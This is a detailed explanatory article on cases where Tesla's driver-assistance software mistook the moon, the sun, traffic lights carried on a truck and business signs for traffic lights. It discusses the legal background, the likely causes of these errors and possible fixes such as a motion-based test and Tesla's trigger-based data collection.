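Slowing for a "signal ahead" sign is sometimes right. The US manual lets road authorities add a flashing yellow beacon to the sign and connect it to the signal, so that it flashes when a driver travelling at the legal speed might arrive at a red light or a queue. But a car that mistakes the beacon for the signal may try to stop at the sign instead of the junction further on, where drivers behind would expect it to stop. The manual recommends these signs where drivers cannot see the signal from far enough away, often because of a bend or the crest of a hill, so the drivers behind may also have little time to react.

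The jerking suggests that the software kept losing the light and finding it again, or kept changing its interpretation of what the light required. Tesla's software slows for both blinking yellow and unlit lights, so if it had consistently tracked the beacon as one traffic light, the car should have slowed steadily, whichever lamp was lit. Tesla had already listed railway crossings and pedestrian-crossing lights among the places where the feature might or might not stop. That warns drivers not to rely on the car there, but does little to help them predict when it will brake.

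### Business signs and the law on lookalikes

There seems to be no well-documented case, at least in English, of a Tesla displaying an amber or yellow business sign as a traffic light. The petrol-station flags come closest. Business Insider reported that a car mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. Other cases may well have gone unrecorded, because an owner has little reason to film a light that appears on screen for a second and does not slow the car, and a false light is easy to overlook among the real ones near a busy junction.

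California's *Vehicle Code section 21465* (Public.Law), last updated in 1967, forbids anyone to display a sign or signal in view of a highway if it imitates or resembles an official one. Florida's *Display of unauthorized signs, signals or markings* (Florida Senate, 2024) uses nearly the same words. New York's *Display of unauthorized signs, signals, or markings* (New York State Senate, 2014) also covers anything "likely to be construed as" an official device. A federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) bans certain classes of advertising sign near Interstate highways from imitating or resembling a traffic signal. The ban was still in the text of CustomsMobile's *General provisions* (2025) in December 2025.

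These laws make sense only if human drivers can also mistake a sign or a lamp for a signal. Sunlight entering the lens of a real signal can also make an unlit lamp look lit to drivers. The national manual recommends visors over the lamps partly to reduce this effect, called "sun phantom".

However, people and cameras mistake different things for traffic lights. Hardly any driver would think a flag with round red letters resembles one, so a ban based on ordinary resemblance would probably not cover it. Extending the ban to anything a car's software misidentifies as a signal would be hard to enforce, because a shop owner cannot know which shapes those are, and they may change with the next software update.

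Road authorities have begun to adapt their signals to cameras, mainly to make real ones easier to detect. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), a chapter of the California transport department's manual, advises agencies that want to help automated driving to place signals consistently along a road, fit them with reflective borders and consider the refresh rate of LED lamps. These lamps can flicker too fast for people to notice, but cameras can still pick it up. Consistent placement could also help cars reject lookalikes if their software treats an unusual position as evidence that a light is not a traffic signal.

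## Summer 2021: a truck carrying traffic lights, then the moon

In early June 2021 the driver of a Tesla Model 3 filmed the car's screen while travelling on a highway at about 80 miles per hour. On the screen, traffic lights seemed to fly out of the back of the truck in front and pass over the car, one after another. Seven weeks later another Tesla owner filmed a similar procession of yellow lights, caused by the moon. The two errors looked much alike on the screen, but the software probably went wrong at a different step in each case.

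### The truck

The driver posted the video to r/teslamotors, a Reddit forum about Tesla, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*. The car's screen drew the other traffic, mostly trucks, as simple boxes, and the lights appeared to come from the box directly ahead. Other users guessed at the cause until the driver posted a second clip, the technology news site Futurism reported. That clip showed a truck carrying deactivated traffic lights, three by Jalopnik's count. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* dates the case to 2 June, when a copy of the second clip appeared on Twitter.

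The false detection is well documented because the clip of the truck shows what the camera was facing. There is no comparable evidence of phantom braking. Futurism noted that the car never seemed to attempt a hard stop, and neither Futurism nor Jalopnik mentioned any slowing.

Some later accounts describe something worse. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) says that the truck caused "disengagements", which normally means that the system switched off or the driver took over. It cites Futurism's article, which doesn't mention any disengagement. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) includes the truck in a list of twelve real failures and says, without giving a source, that the truck led to "premature stops". The paper also attributes unnecessary stops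 to waving flags, although the car in the 2020 flag video was already stationary. Both papers are about recognising such scenes, so little of their research depends on whether this car braked, but the truck doesn't belong in a count of phantom braking cases.

It is less clear why the car did not slow, since Tesla's traffic-light feature responds to unlit signals too. The driver may not have switched the feature on, or the software may have required stronger evidence for braking than for drawing a light. A third possible explanation is that the software lets a Tesla follow another vehicle through a light without the driver's confirmation. If this exception already covered unlit signals in June 2021, as it does now, the Tesla could have followed the truck through the lights the truck was carrying.

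Jalopnik thought it lucky that the truck was not carrying stop signs, because they would have made the car stop in the middle of the highway. That may be right, but the feature was designed to slow the car for both traffic lights and stop signs. Without knowing whether the feature was on, nobody can say that the cargo made the difference.

### The moon

Jordan Nelson, who posts about Teslas on Twitter, addressed his video to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and suggested that Musk's team look into the moon "tricking the autopilot system". Business Insider wrote that he posted it on a Thursday, which was 22 July, but copies of the post are dated 23 July. Both dates can be right, because a post made late on a Thursday evening in America is dated Friday in time zones further east.

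SlashGear described a highway at twilight, with other cars' headlights on and what looked like a full moon in the distance. The moon was a day or so short of full. A nearly full moon rises around sunset, so it is still low in the early evening and looks yellow because its light passes through more air. It therefore looks most like a yellow traffic light when many people are driving.

The evidence of a false detection is even stronger than for the truck because, as Udayavani noted, the video shows the screen and the view through the windscreen together. Business Insider reported that another owner replied with a video of the same thing, so a fault specific to Nelson's car probably isn't the explanation.

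Accounts differ on whether the car slowed. Input, an online technology magazine, wrote that it slowed gently for each light, while Robitzki described a steady 64 miles per hour. Nelson's own description, a slight hesitation, fits both. A car that decelerates at 0.3 metres per second squared for half a second loses 0.15 metres per second, or about a third of a mile per hour. Someone in the car might feel this, but a speed display in whole miles per hour would often not change.

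The popular science site IFLScience went further, reporting that Teslas kept mistaking full moons for amber lights and that this was scaring owners. It based this claim on only two videos.

### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or neither

Reports of these cases mix up two names, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Nelson referred to Autopilot, Tesla's name for its basic driver assistance, which includes Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. Jalopnik attributed the moon error to Full Self-Driving. NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021) has Autopilot in its headline and "full self-driving" in its caption. The AI Incident Database files the moon case under Autopilot and the truck case under FSD, although Futurism and Jalopnik had both called the truck case an Autopilot error.

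Neither label shows whether the car could have slowed for a false light. That depended on whether the owner had switched on Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, a separate feature. Nelson's account of a hesitation suggests it was on in his car, but the truck video doesn't show whether it was on.

### Why the lights came in a stream

The videos do not show how Tesla's software kept producing new lights, so any explanation is an inference. The mechanism suggested earlier for the moon is that the software fixes each detected light to a point on the road and creates another once the car has passed it. This would also work for the truck, because its lamps stay the same distance ahead of the car.

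The spacing of the lights would depend on how strictly the software matches new detections to old ones. If the moon is about 7 degrees up and looks as large as a signal lamp 33 metres away, the software could place a light at that distance, 4.1 metres above the camera. A real light there would climb in the image as the car approached, but the moon stays where it was. At 65 miles per hour, the mismatch would reach 1 degree after about 0.14 seconds. If that were the limit for a match, the software would add about seven new lights a second. With a limit of 5 degrees, it would add about two a second. If it kept each light until the car had passed it, it would add one every 1.1 seconds.

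Udayavani described one light coming closer and passing before the next appeared, which fits the looser kinds of matching. The constant stream of lights from the truck could mean stricter matching, but three lamps would also produce more lights than one moon. Anyone with the original videos could check this by counting the lights and timing the gaps between them.

If this explanation is right, the distance estimate was much better for the truck's lamps than for the moon. The lamps were real signal lamps of the usual size, so an estimate from their size would have been roughly correct, and the software's mistake was to treat them as fixed to the road. For the moon, the same calculation gives 33 metres instead of about 384,000 kilometres, which is too short by a factor of more than ten million. The screen looked much the same in both cases because the software turned one steady object into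 many fixed ones.

### A test by motion

A single image may contain too little information to tell a low moon from a 300-millimetre lamp 33 metres away and 4.1 metres above the camera, because both can appear at the same height and the same width. But the match does not last once the car moves. At 29 metres per second, or about 65 miles per hour, the car covers 14.5 metres in half a second:

| | Distance ahead | Apparent width | Angle above the horizon |
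|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, at the start | 33 m | 0.52° | 7° |
| Lamp, half a second later | 18.5 m | 0.93° | 12.5° |
| Moon, at both times | about 384,000 km | 0.52° | 7° |

With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, the lamp would widen from 9 to 16 pixels and rise from 124 to 222 pixels above the centre of the image. The moon would stay 9 pixels wide and 124 pixels above the centre. The difference in position, almost 100 pixels, is much easier to measure than the difference in width, which the glow around a bright lamp could hide.

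The software would need only 0.14 seconds, rather than the full half second. By then a real lamp should have climbed about 17 pixels, roughly how far the image shifts when the car pitches by 1 degree on a bump. After that, a bump of that size can no longer explain why the light has not risen.

The same test would rule out the lamps on the truck. A car travelling at 80 miles per hour would pass under a fixed signal 40 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds. After half a second, the signal would be 22 metres away and look about 1.8 times as large. The truck's lamps stay the same size and in the same place in the image as long as the Tesla follows at the same distance. Software that compared the expected change with the actual one could reject both the moon and the lamps without identifying either.

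Unlike the research cars' size check, which relied on a map of the signals, the motion test needs only the car's speed and a few images, so it also works on unmapped roads. Its main weakness is at long range. A lamp 4.1 metres above the camera and 150 metres ahead climbs only about 3 pixels in half a second, so a car might have to wait several seconds for a reliable result. This is less of a problem with the moon, because software that estimates distance from size would place it close to the car, where a real lamp would move quickly through the image.

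Anything that looks like a traffic light passes the test if it stays in one place, so the petrol-station flags and flashing warning lamps of 2020 would have passed, as would traffic lights on a parked truck.

Requiring a light to appear in several consecutive frames cannot replace this test, because the moon and the cargo are present in every frame. Requiring more frames would not help much, because both errors would last longer than the wait, and the car might brake late for a real signal. At 40 frames a second, waiting for 100 frames would take 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 80 miles per hour travels almost 90 metres.

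Simple tracking, which searches for each light near its last position in the image, could even follow the moon or the truck's lamps more easily than a real signal, because a real signal moves faster and faster towards the edge of the image as the car approaches. The extra frames are useful only if the software checks that the light has moved as a fixed lamp should.

### The sun

Owners had reported the same kind of error with the sun a year before the moon video. In *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk*, a thread on the forum Tesla Motors Club, a driver described heading towards the sun on a freeway at 65 miles per hour. Smoke from fires in Southern California had turned the sun into a small red disc above the horizon, straight ahead of the car's lane. The screen showed a red light several times, and the car slowed. The car's software version dated from 2020, and the driver took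 a photograph while Autopilot was still on.

He estimated that the sun looked about as large as a traffic light seen 100 feet (30 metres) from a junction. This is close to the calculated distance of 33 metres at which a traffic light would look as large as the sun or the moon.

The red sun is a better case of phantom braking than the moon. The driver said the car slowed gradually, as it did for a real red light, while Nelson felt only a hesitation with the moon. Colour could explain the difference. Tesla's manual makes an exception for a light that turns yellow too late for the car to stop, but not for a red light. If the software placed both objects 33 metres ahead, it might therefore drive on under the yellow moon and brake for the red sun.

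The gradual slowing does not fit that explanation well, though. Stopping within 33 metres from 65 miles per hour would take harder braking than ordinary tyres allow. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 210 metres, and a lamp would have to be 1.9 metres across to look as wide as the sun from that distance. Perhaps the software did not use size to judge the distance, or perhaps it began to brake for one false light after another and dropped each before the braking became hard. The driver's account is compatible with either.

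Another driver in the same thread had stopped at traffic lights in Seattle, facing the sun. The screen showed the sun as a third light that switched between yellow and red, and disappeared once the car began to move. The driver guessed that the software mistook the sun for a traffic light because there were real ones on either side of it. That is plausible, and would mean that the context made the error more likely.

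Another possible explanation is that motion can't distinguish a real lamp from the sun while the car stands still, because both stay put in the image. Once the car moves, only the lamp shifts. The software may have checked for this difference, but if so, the check did not stop the freeway driver's car from repeatedly showing a red light at 65 miles per hour.

In these reports, the colour of the traffic light on the screen followed the colour of the sun or moon. The smoky red sun appeared as a red light, the orange sun in Seattle alternated between red and yellow, and the slightly orange sun that another Model 3 owner saw through haze appeared as a yellow light, as did the yellow moon. This would be expected if the software first identified a bright disc as a lamp and then classified its colour. The reports also suggest that smoke and haze contribute to the problem, because they dim the sun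 enough for it to look like a lamp instead of a patch of glare.

Low sun can also cause errors with real signals by shining into them. InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better* mentions an owner who said on Reddit that FSD had misread a yellow light when sunlight hit the signal directly. In that case the car had found the right object but got its state wrong. The motion test can't catch this error, because a real signal moves through the image as expected.

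### The wrong object and the wrong role

A better classifier could in principle reject the moon because its face is mottled and it has no housing. The mistake is still a recognition error, although little of that detail is visible when the moon is 9 pixels across.

Detecting the lights on the truck is harder to classify as an error. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a blog post published three days after the clip of the truck appeared, said one could argue that the computer was "doing it right", since there really were traffic lights ahead. Elhafsi and colleagues likewise call such detections arguably correct. They use the term semantic anomaly for a scene in which each object is familiar but the combination is not. A system can recognise both the truck and the traffic lights with full confidence and still respond wrongly to the combination.

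The Tesla's software seems to have had the information it needed, because its screen showed the truck and the lights in the same place, but it apparently did not connect the two. A rule that discounts any signal head within the outline of a moving vehicle would connect them. The rule would need some care, because a real signal beyond a truck can briefly overlap it in the image. Unlike the cargo, though, a real signal would soon drift out of the truck's outline.

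The motion test rules out the moon whenever the car is moving at a reasonable speed. It works only partly for traffic lights carried on a truck, because when the truck is parked, they grow and climb in the image much as installed lights do. In that case, the only evidence against them is that they are on a truck.

### What commentators made of it

Futurism quoted Max Little, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham and MIT, who guessed that Tesla's training data had not included a truck like this. He took the case as a sign that recording more data would probably never be enough for full autonomy.

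His guess about the truck is reasonable, but a lack of pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because any large collection of evening driving footage is likely to contain the moon many times. The network also has to learn in training that the moon is not a signal.

Elhafsi and colleagues give a reason to take Little's broader point seriously. They note that common datasets, such as BDD100K for driving, do not have separate labels for working traffic lights and ones that drivers should disregard. A network trained on such labels would learn to report the lights on a truck however many trucks it was shown. More of the same data would not fix this, as Little says, but different labels might, as might video that let a network learn how fixed signals appear to move. Engineers can also program the motion test without extra data. The truck is good evidence that Tesla's software lacked a particular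 check in 2021, but weak evidence about what is ultimately possible.

Jalopnik expected Tesla to be able to write a special case for the truck, which would work until a different-looking truck came along. That is a fair objection to a rule based on appearance, but not to one based on motion, since the car could recognize any truck it is following by the distance the truck keeps.

Some Tesla fans proposed giving the neural networks data on the moon's future path, an idea Input reported with some scorn. The proposal has some merit, because astronomers can calculate the moon's position for any time and place far more precisely than this task requires, and the car has data on the time, its location and its approximate heading. It could mark the part of the image where the moon should be and give less weight to any light detected there. This would be a map prior in reverse, recording where a false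 light is likely to appear, and it would also work for the sun. However, the car would also give less weight to a real signal in front of the moon, and the method wouldn't help with trucks. The motion test covers more cases and doesn't require calculating the moon's position.

Business Insider was more critical, arguing that the mistake could not be excused as the result of an extreme situation because the moon is always there. It said a self-driving system should recognise that the moon is hundreds of thousands of miles away. Robitzki also doubted that the moon should be called an "edge case", the industry's term for a rare situation that a system handles badly.

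A camera on a moving car cannot measure the moon's distance. Over half a second at 65 miles per hour, a light 1 kilometre away and 7 degrees up would shift by less than 2 pixels and the moon would not shift at all, so the two would be hard to tell apart. But the car only has to establish that the light is not 33 metres away, and its motion is more than enough for that.

The moon is a common sight, but the conditions for this error are less common, because the moon has to be low, yellow, nearly full, clear of cloud and straight ahead. At middle latitudes a rising moon climbs roughly 10 degrees an hour, so it spends less than half an hour between 5 and 9 degrees up. If each driver met these conditions only once a year, a fleet of a million cars would still have about 2,700 encounters a day on average, concentrated around each full moon. Business Insider is therefore right that a manufacturer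 has to plan for them, even if most drivers never notice one.

With so many opportunities for the error, one might expect more than two videos. The two videos don't show whether the software needed some further condition to make the mistake, such as a particular shade of yellow, or whether drivers saw the false lights and did not bother to film them.

Business Insider concluded by arguing that recognising too many traffic lights is safer than recognising too few. That is a fair description of the choice if raising the confidence threshold is the only way to remove false lights, and accepting too many is probably right at a junction. The argument is much weaker on a highway, where, as Business Insider also warned, unexpected slowing at speed could endanger the driver and others. The motion test could ease this trade-off by filtering out the moon on highways, with a fraction of a second's delay,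 without making the car less sensitive to faint signals elsewhere.

### Who gets to see these errors

Researchers were still using the truck as an example in 2025. No later moon case seems to have drawn as much attention as Nelson's, but this is weak evidence that cars stopped making the mistake, because cases became public only when someone noticed a light on the screen, filmed it and posted the video.

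The same selection probably affects which makes of car appear. Teslas display the traffic lights their software detects, so a false one is visible and often funny. If another manufacturer's car made the same error without showing it, the driver might notice only a slight loss of speed and have no reason to connect it to the moon.

Owners were also unsure whether their complaints reached the company. When the driver who had photographed the red sun asked how to report it, one forum member recommended the car's "bug report" voice command. Another insisted that the command only marks the stored logs, which stay in the car until a service centre retrieves them. A third, citing contacts at Tesla, disagreed.

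Input noted that a new rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, required manufacturers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Neither the car behind the truck nor Nelson's car crashed, so the rule did not require Tesla to report either case.

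## Since 2021: what Tesla and other manufacturers said and changed

Neither Tesla nor Elon Musk seems to have replied publicly to the moon video or the truck video, though a short reply on Twitter could have gone unreported. SlashGear and Input both noted that Musk had not commented on the moon video but thought he might, because he often answered owners on Twitter. Reporters had few other people to ask, since Tesla had disbanded its press office by April 2021, according to Fortune (2021).

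Tesla has sometimes corrected such errors, however. Soon after the traffic-light feature came out, a car mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign. Business Insider reported that Tesla dealt with the problem in a later software update, and that Burger King offered a free Whopper to any owner whose car stopped at one of its signs by accident. Tesla may have corrected the moon error just as quietly, so its silence is weak evidence of whether it did.

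### The warning in the manual

Tesla warns owners about false lights in general terms. According to its Model S manual, the feature may "inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly. This covers the moon, the truck and the flags, though it doesn't mention them. Tesla also lists direct sunlight as a problem, but only because it can interfere with the camera's view, so a driver who reads this would expect the car to miss a real light against the sun rather than brake for the sun itself.

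Tesla tells drivers never to predict where the feature will stop and says that its list of limitations is incomplete. This is sound advice against trusting the car too much, but a driver who knew that a low moon could cause trouble would press the accelerator sooner. Tesla's general reminder that drivers can take over by braking doesn't help here, because braking for a false light with a car close behind makes the danger worse.

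Tesla also says in the manual that the feature works best on roads that Teslas often use. It gives no reason, but it may be learning from where its cars stop. If so, thousands of Teslas passing a point on a highway without stopping would be good evidence that there is no traffic light there.

### Collecting examples from customers' cars

In June 2021, between the two videos, Tesla's head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, told a workshop at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition how the company corrects its neural networks. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) has the fullest account. His main example was using cameras instead of radar to measure the distance and speed of objects. Tesla could also use the method for false traffic lights, though he did not present it as a cure for them.

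Tesla first installs a new network in customers' cars in shadow mode, in which the network processes the camera images but does not control the car. Software compares its output with the existing network's output, the radar data and the driver's actions. Small programs called triggers detect disagreements, or situations that engineers want to study, and request a video clip. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* (2021) reported 221 hand-written triggers and raised the possibility of a 222nd for unlit traffic lights on a truck.

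Tesla then labels the clips on its own computers, using networks that are too slow to run in a car but can process a clip both forwards and backwards. People check and correct the results. Having the complete clip would be especially useful for the moon, because it shows whether the car ever reached the supposed light. Engineers turn the errors into tests for the next version, add similar clips to the training data, retrain the network and install it in the cars again.

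According to TechTalks, Tesla went through seven rounds of this and spent four months developing the triggers. The final collection held a million ten-second clips, about 2,800 hours of driving. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes an earlier search that gave Tesla tens of thousands of new examples of stop signs, which it used to make its network more accurate. So the method can work for objects that control traffic.

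### What a trigger for the moon or for cargo would need

*System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, describes how to build a trigger. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of what they are looking for, along with counterexamples, and run them through the network already in the cars. They then train a small classifier on the output of one of the network's inner layers, such as the second to last.

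The cars download this classifier without any change to their driving software. It scores what the cameras record, and the car uploads images that score above a threshold, with details such as the time, place, speed and braking. Tesla can limit the uploads, for instance to one every 30 minutes. The patent fits the talk well, though a patent shows what a company wanted to protect and not necessarily what it uses.

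A moon trigger of this type would depend on the same network that mistook the moon for a lamp. If the chosen layer represents the two in nearly the same way, a small classifier cannot tell them apart. Engineers could try an earlier layer, which may preserve more of the difference.

They could also ignore appearance and use the driver's behaviour. If a network in shadow mode reports a red light straight ahead and the driver continues at 65 miles per hour, the network is probably wrong. That trigger would collect clips of the moon, the sun and the truck's lights. It would also collect clips of drivers running red lights, so people would still have to sort them.

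codecompass00 explains in *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* that a trigger for tunnel exits can be set to run only near tunnels on the map. A moon trigger could likewise narrow its search by running only when the moon is low and ahead of the car. This would be safer than the way Tesla fans proposed using the moon's calculated position, because a mistake would waste a clip instead of hiding a real signal.

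Errors tied to one place should be even easier to trace. Business Insider described an owner whose car always stopped at the same spot, where a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign. Tesla would need only a few reports from there to find the cause.

Cars probably encounter a low yellow moon often enough for a trigger to work. Suppose that a million cars have 2,700 such encounters a day, as in the earlier estimate, that each car drives for an hour a day, and that the trigger goes off wrongly once every 100 hours of driving. It would collect 10,000 useless clips a day and up to 2,700 useful ones, so up to about one clip in five would be useful. At ten seconds each, a day's clips would last about 35 hours, which a small team could review.

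Trucks carrying traffic lights are much rarer. If the fleet met five a day, only about one clip in 2,000 would show such a truck. Collecting 1,000 examples would take 200 days and bring in about two million useless clips. Rarity causes the same difficulty for a detector on a motorway.

A narrower trigger, such as one for a signal head inside the outline of a truck, would reduce the waste. Tesla's engineers had already thought of something similar, since TechTalks lists cars with objects on top among the situations they singled out. But the new clips would help only if their labels marked the lamps as cargo or recorded the lamps as moving at the truck's speed.

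### Can Tesla run out of rare cases?

Someone has to think of each narrow trigger. When an audience member asked whether Tesla could automate this, Karpathy called it very tricky. He said general triggers would not represent the actual errors well, and a person has to "intuit" that something like a tunnel exit is a problem. Engineers are therefore likely to write a trigger for an odd case only after a car has misread it.

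Tesla is betting that the size of its fleet will make up for this. Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, described the bet as one on a mountain of video from customers' cars against the smaller amount of laser data that rivals collect. For false traffic lights, the outcome depends on how many kinds of lookalike there are and how often each occurs. A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how much remains to be discovered:

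chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen so far.

If Tesla had reviewed 10,000 false lights and 50 of them were each the only one of their kind, about one in 200 further false lights would be of a new kind. More data usually lowers this rate, but it is unlikely to reach zero while people keep putting up new signs and loading trucks in new ways. Max Little, the mathematician who doubted that more data could lead to full autonomy, was therefore probably right that the list of kinds of false lights has no end.

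In a driver-assistance feature, though, some false traffic lights are acceptable if the errors are rare and mild enough for drivers to handle. Tesla could use its own clips to estimate how common and serious these errors are, but it does not seem to have published the figures.

### Networks with a memory

At Tesla's AI Day in August 2021, a month after the moon video, Karpathy described a change that could help keep cars from mistaking the moon for a signal, without any special trigger. *Tesla AI day 2021*, by pharath, is an unofficial transcript of the event.

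Tesla's earlier networks analysed one image at a time. A shared part processed the image, and separate branches used the result for tasks such as detecting cars or traffic lights. They already used some context. Karpathy explained that the network could combine the details of a small, doubtful patch with the wider view, where a patch at the vanishing point of a highway is more likely to be a car. This works well for cars, but the same kind of context could make a network more likely to mistake the moon for a traffic light.

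Tesla's next design combined images from all eight cameras in one network, which places objects directly in a three-dimensional model of the surroundings that Tesla calls vector space. The older software found kerbs and lines in each image and projected them onto the road, where errors in estimated distance ruined the result. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light involves an extreme error in distance, but combining cameras does little to correct it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, two cameras 10 centimetres apart would record a lamp 33 metres away at positions only about 3 pixels apart. The moon would be at the same position in both images, but the glow of a lamp can easily hide a 3-pixel difference.

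The car's own motion gives a much larger difference, and Tesla's new network had the means to use it. Tesla added a queue that stores information from earlier images along with the car's speed and acceleration. The queue gets a new entry about every 27 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 80 centimetres. Five or six entries cover the 0.14 seconds that the motion test needs for the moon.

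The queue also stores an entry each time the car travels a fixed distance. Karpathy explained that, without these entries, a car waiting at a red light would lose its record of the signs and lane markings it had passed. That record could help the network determine which light applies to which lane.

A network that has the information may still not use it. Nobody programs the test into such a network, so it has to learn the test from correctly labeled clips, including some labeled "no traffic light". Karpathy included traffic lights among the objects in vector space, but his examples of why memory matters were hidden cars, parked cars and the layout of the road.

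Tesla has also proposed a simpler use of memory. The Daily Upside described a Tesla patent filing for a system that follows objects over time and applies a threshold to check that they are real. If the threshold depends only on how steadily an object appears, the moon would easily pass it.

### Connecting lights to lanes

In May 2022 Tesla claimed that version 10.12 of FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving, reduced false slowdowns related to traffic controls. In its release notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Here are FSD Beta 10.12 Release Notes* (2022), Tesla attributed the improvement to "better integration with lane structure" and also mentioned improved behaviour at yellow lights.

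The notes contain no details of this integration. Presumably the software became better at matching each light to a lane that the light controls. A light that matches no lane would then be less likely to slow the car. This could work for the moon or the truck's lights on a highway, as long as the software recognised there was no junction ahead. If the software matched the moon to the lane directly below it, the change could have no effect or make the error worse.

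Tesla gave no figure for the reduction, although it gave figures for other changes in the same notes. For example, it said adding 41,000 clips had solved 48 per cent of recorded failures in judging whether a vehicle was parked. Musk told owners to expect "some two steps forward, one step back situations" with the new version, so it could have introduced new errors even if it improved on average.

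Later in 2022, Tesla made a more specific claim about slip lanes, which let turning cars bypass the main junction. Some slip lanes have their own traffic light and others only a yield sign. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022), Tesla said the software had become better at telling which applied, and that this reduced false slowdowns when nothing relevant was present. The change concerns real signals that control other traffic, so it has little to do with mistaking the moon for a signal.

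Version 10.69 of Tesla's software added coarse map data, including the number of lanes and how they connect, to the neural network that works out the lane layout. Tesla reported a 44 per cent lower error rate for the layout. Better knowledge of the road could help a car recognise that it is on a highway without junctions.

In the same version, Tesla switched its occupancy network, which maps the space that objects fill, from single images to video. Tesla was still adding memory to parts of its system a year after AI Day, so the date of Karpathy's talk does not show when the traffic-light software got memory.

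The two main changes would help with different errors:

| Error | Memory of earlier frames | Connecting lights to lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Moon or sun over a highway | Could help, because the object does not move in the image as a nearby lamp would | Could help if the software recognises that there is no junction |
| Traffic lights on a moving truck | Could help, because the lights move with the truck | Could help if the software recognises that there is no junction |
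| Lettering on a flag beside a junction | Little help, because the flag stays in one place | Little help if a signal could stand there |
| Working signal for another lane | Little help in rejecting it, because it is a real, fixed signal | Could help directly |

The release notes don't prove any of this, because Tesla published no test of these cases. They also describe FSD Beta, while owners and reporters mostly attributed the 2021 errors to Autopilot. Improvements to FSD Beta may not have reached cars that had only Autopilot.

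### When one network does the driving

Tesla made a larger change with version 12 of FSD, which it began releasing to ordinary owners in early 2024. It describes this version as an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands.

In the older kind of system, the software lists a false light as a clear entry, such as a yellow light 33 metres ahead in the car's lane, and a rule then makes the car stop. An end-to-end network may contain no such entry, because information about the light can be spread across thousands of numbers that also represent the road, the weather and the other cars.

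The way such a network learns has a real advantage for false lights. In its simplest form, training makes the network copy the drivers in recorded clips by reducing

training error = average over all clips of (network's acceleration − driver's acceleration)².

Drivers don't brake for the moon, so training a network on clips of their driving penalizes it for slowing down when the moon is in view. Nobody has to label the moon or decide whether a traffic light carried on a truck should count as a traffic light.

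Rare cases have little effect on an average, however. Suppose that the moon is in a troublesome position in one clip out of 100,000, and that the network brakes for it at 2 metres per second squared while the driver keeps a steady speed. This adds 0.00004 to the average squared error. An error of just 0.1 metres per second squared in every clip adds 0.01, 250 times as much. Training would therefore put far more pressure on the network to drive smoothly than to ignore the moon, unless engineers gave moon clips extra weight, and they would again need triggers to find those clips. Tesla has not published its exact training method, but any method based on averages has this difficulty.

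A network that copies drivers can also learn to respond to the wrong cue. In 2021 TechTalks noted that such networks have trouble with cause and effect. Other cars usually slow down at a red light, so a network might learn to rely on them instead of the light. It might then ignore the moon when traffic is flowing, but it might also drive through a real red light on an empty road.

### What owners can still check

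In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, Musk said that people could check whether the car knew what was going on by comparing its screen with the view outside. He was describing a system that put lanes, traffic lights and cars into one model of the surroundings and drew the screen from it. With an end-to-end network, the part that draws a traffic light may be separate from the part that drives. A false light on the screen might then have no effect on how the car drives, and the car could slow for the moon without drawing a light.

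Owners can still observe how the car behaves, but they can't easily work out why. Fritz Hasler reviewed version 14 in CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026). He drove a new Model Y for three months and almost never had to step in for safety, but in Iron Mountain, Michigan, the car went straight from a turning lane despite the right-turn arrow on the road.

Hasler suspected the map did not show the turning lane. He may be right, but the cameras could have missed the arrow, or the network could have given it too little weight. His review mentions no false traffic lights, though one car driven mostly around a small Wisconsin town would have had few chances to make that mistake.

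Repeated drives give better evidence than a single video. In *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* (August 2026), Williams described a driver whose car did not slow for a fallen tree at night. The driver returned to the spot three more times and got the same result each time.

An owner could test the moon in a similar way by driving the same stretch of highway on evenings with and without it and recording the car's speed. Showing that the error is rare would take longer. If the car never slows in a number of independent drives, the true rate is probably below

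3 ÷ number of drives,

with 95 per cent confidence. It would take 300 drives without a false slowdown to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. The moon is low and nearly full on only a few evenings a month, and Tesla would probably change the software before one owner could finish.

Good results from a newer car may not apply to an older one. The car that failed to slow for the tree was running FSD v14.1 Lite, which Tesla introduced in June 2026 for cars with its older computer, Hardware 3. Williams says these cars have 1.2-megapixel cameras, compared with 5 megapixels on newer cars. If both cameras cover the same field of view, a moon 9 pixels wide in the older camera would be about 18 pixels wide in the newer one. The older cars' software has less detail to tell a bare disc from a lamp in a housing. Their computer also has less memory, which may limit how much earlier video the software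 can use.

### Maps and laser scanners

Karpathy argued in 2021 that detailed maps were impractical. He said other companies scan an area with lasers and then add the lanes and traffic lights by hand, and that nobody could keep such a map up to date everywhere. He said that in a Tesla everything happened "for the first time, in the car".

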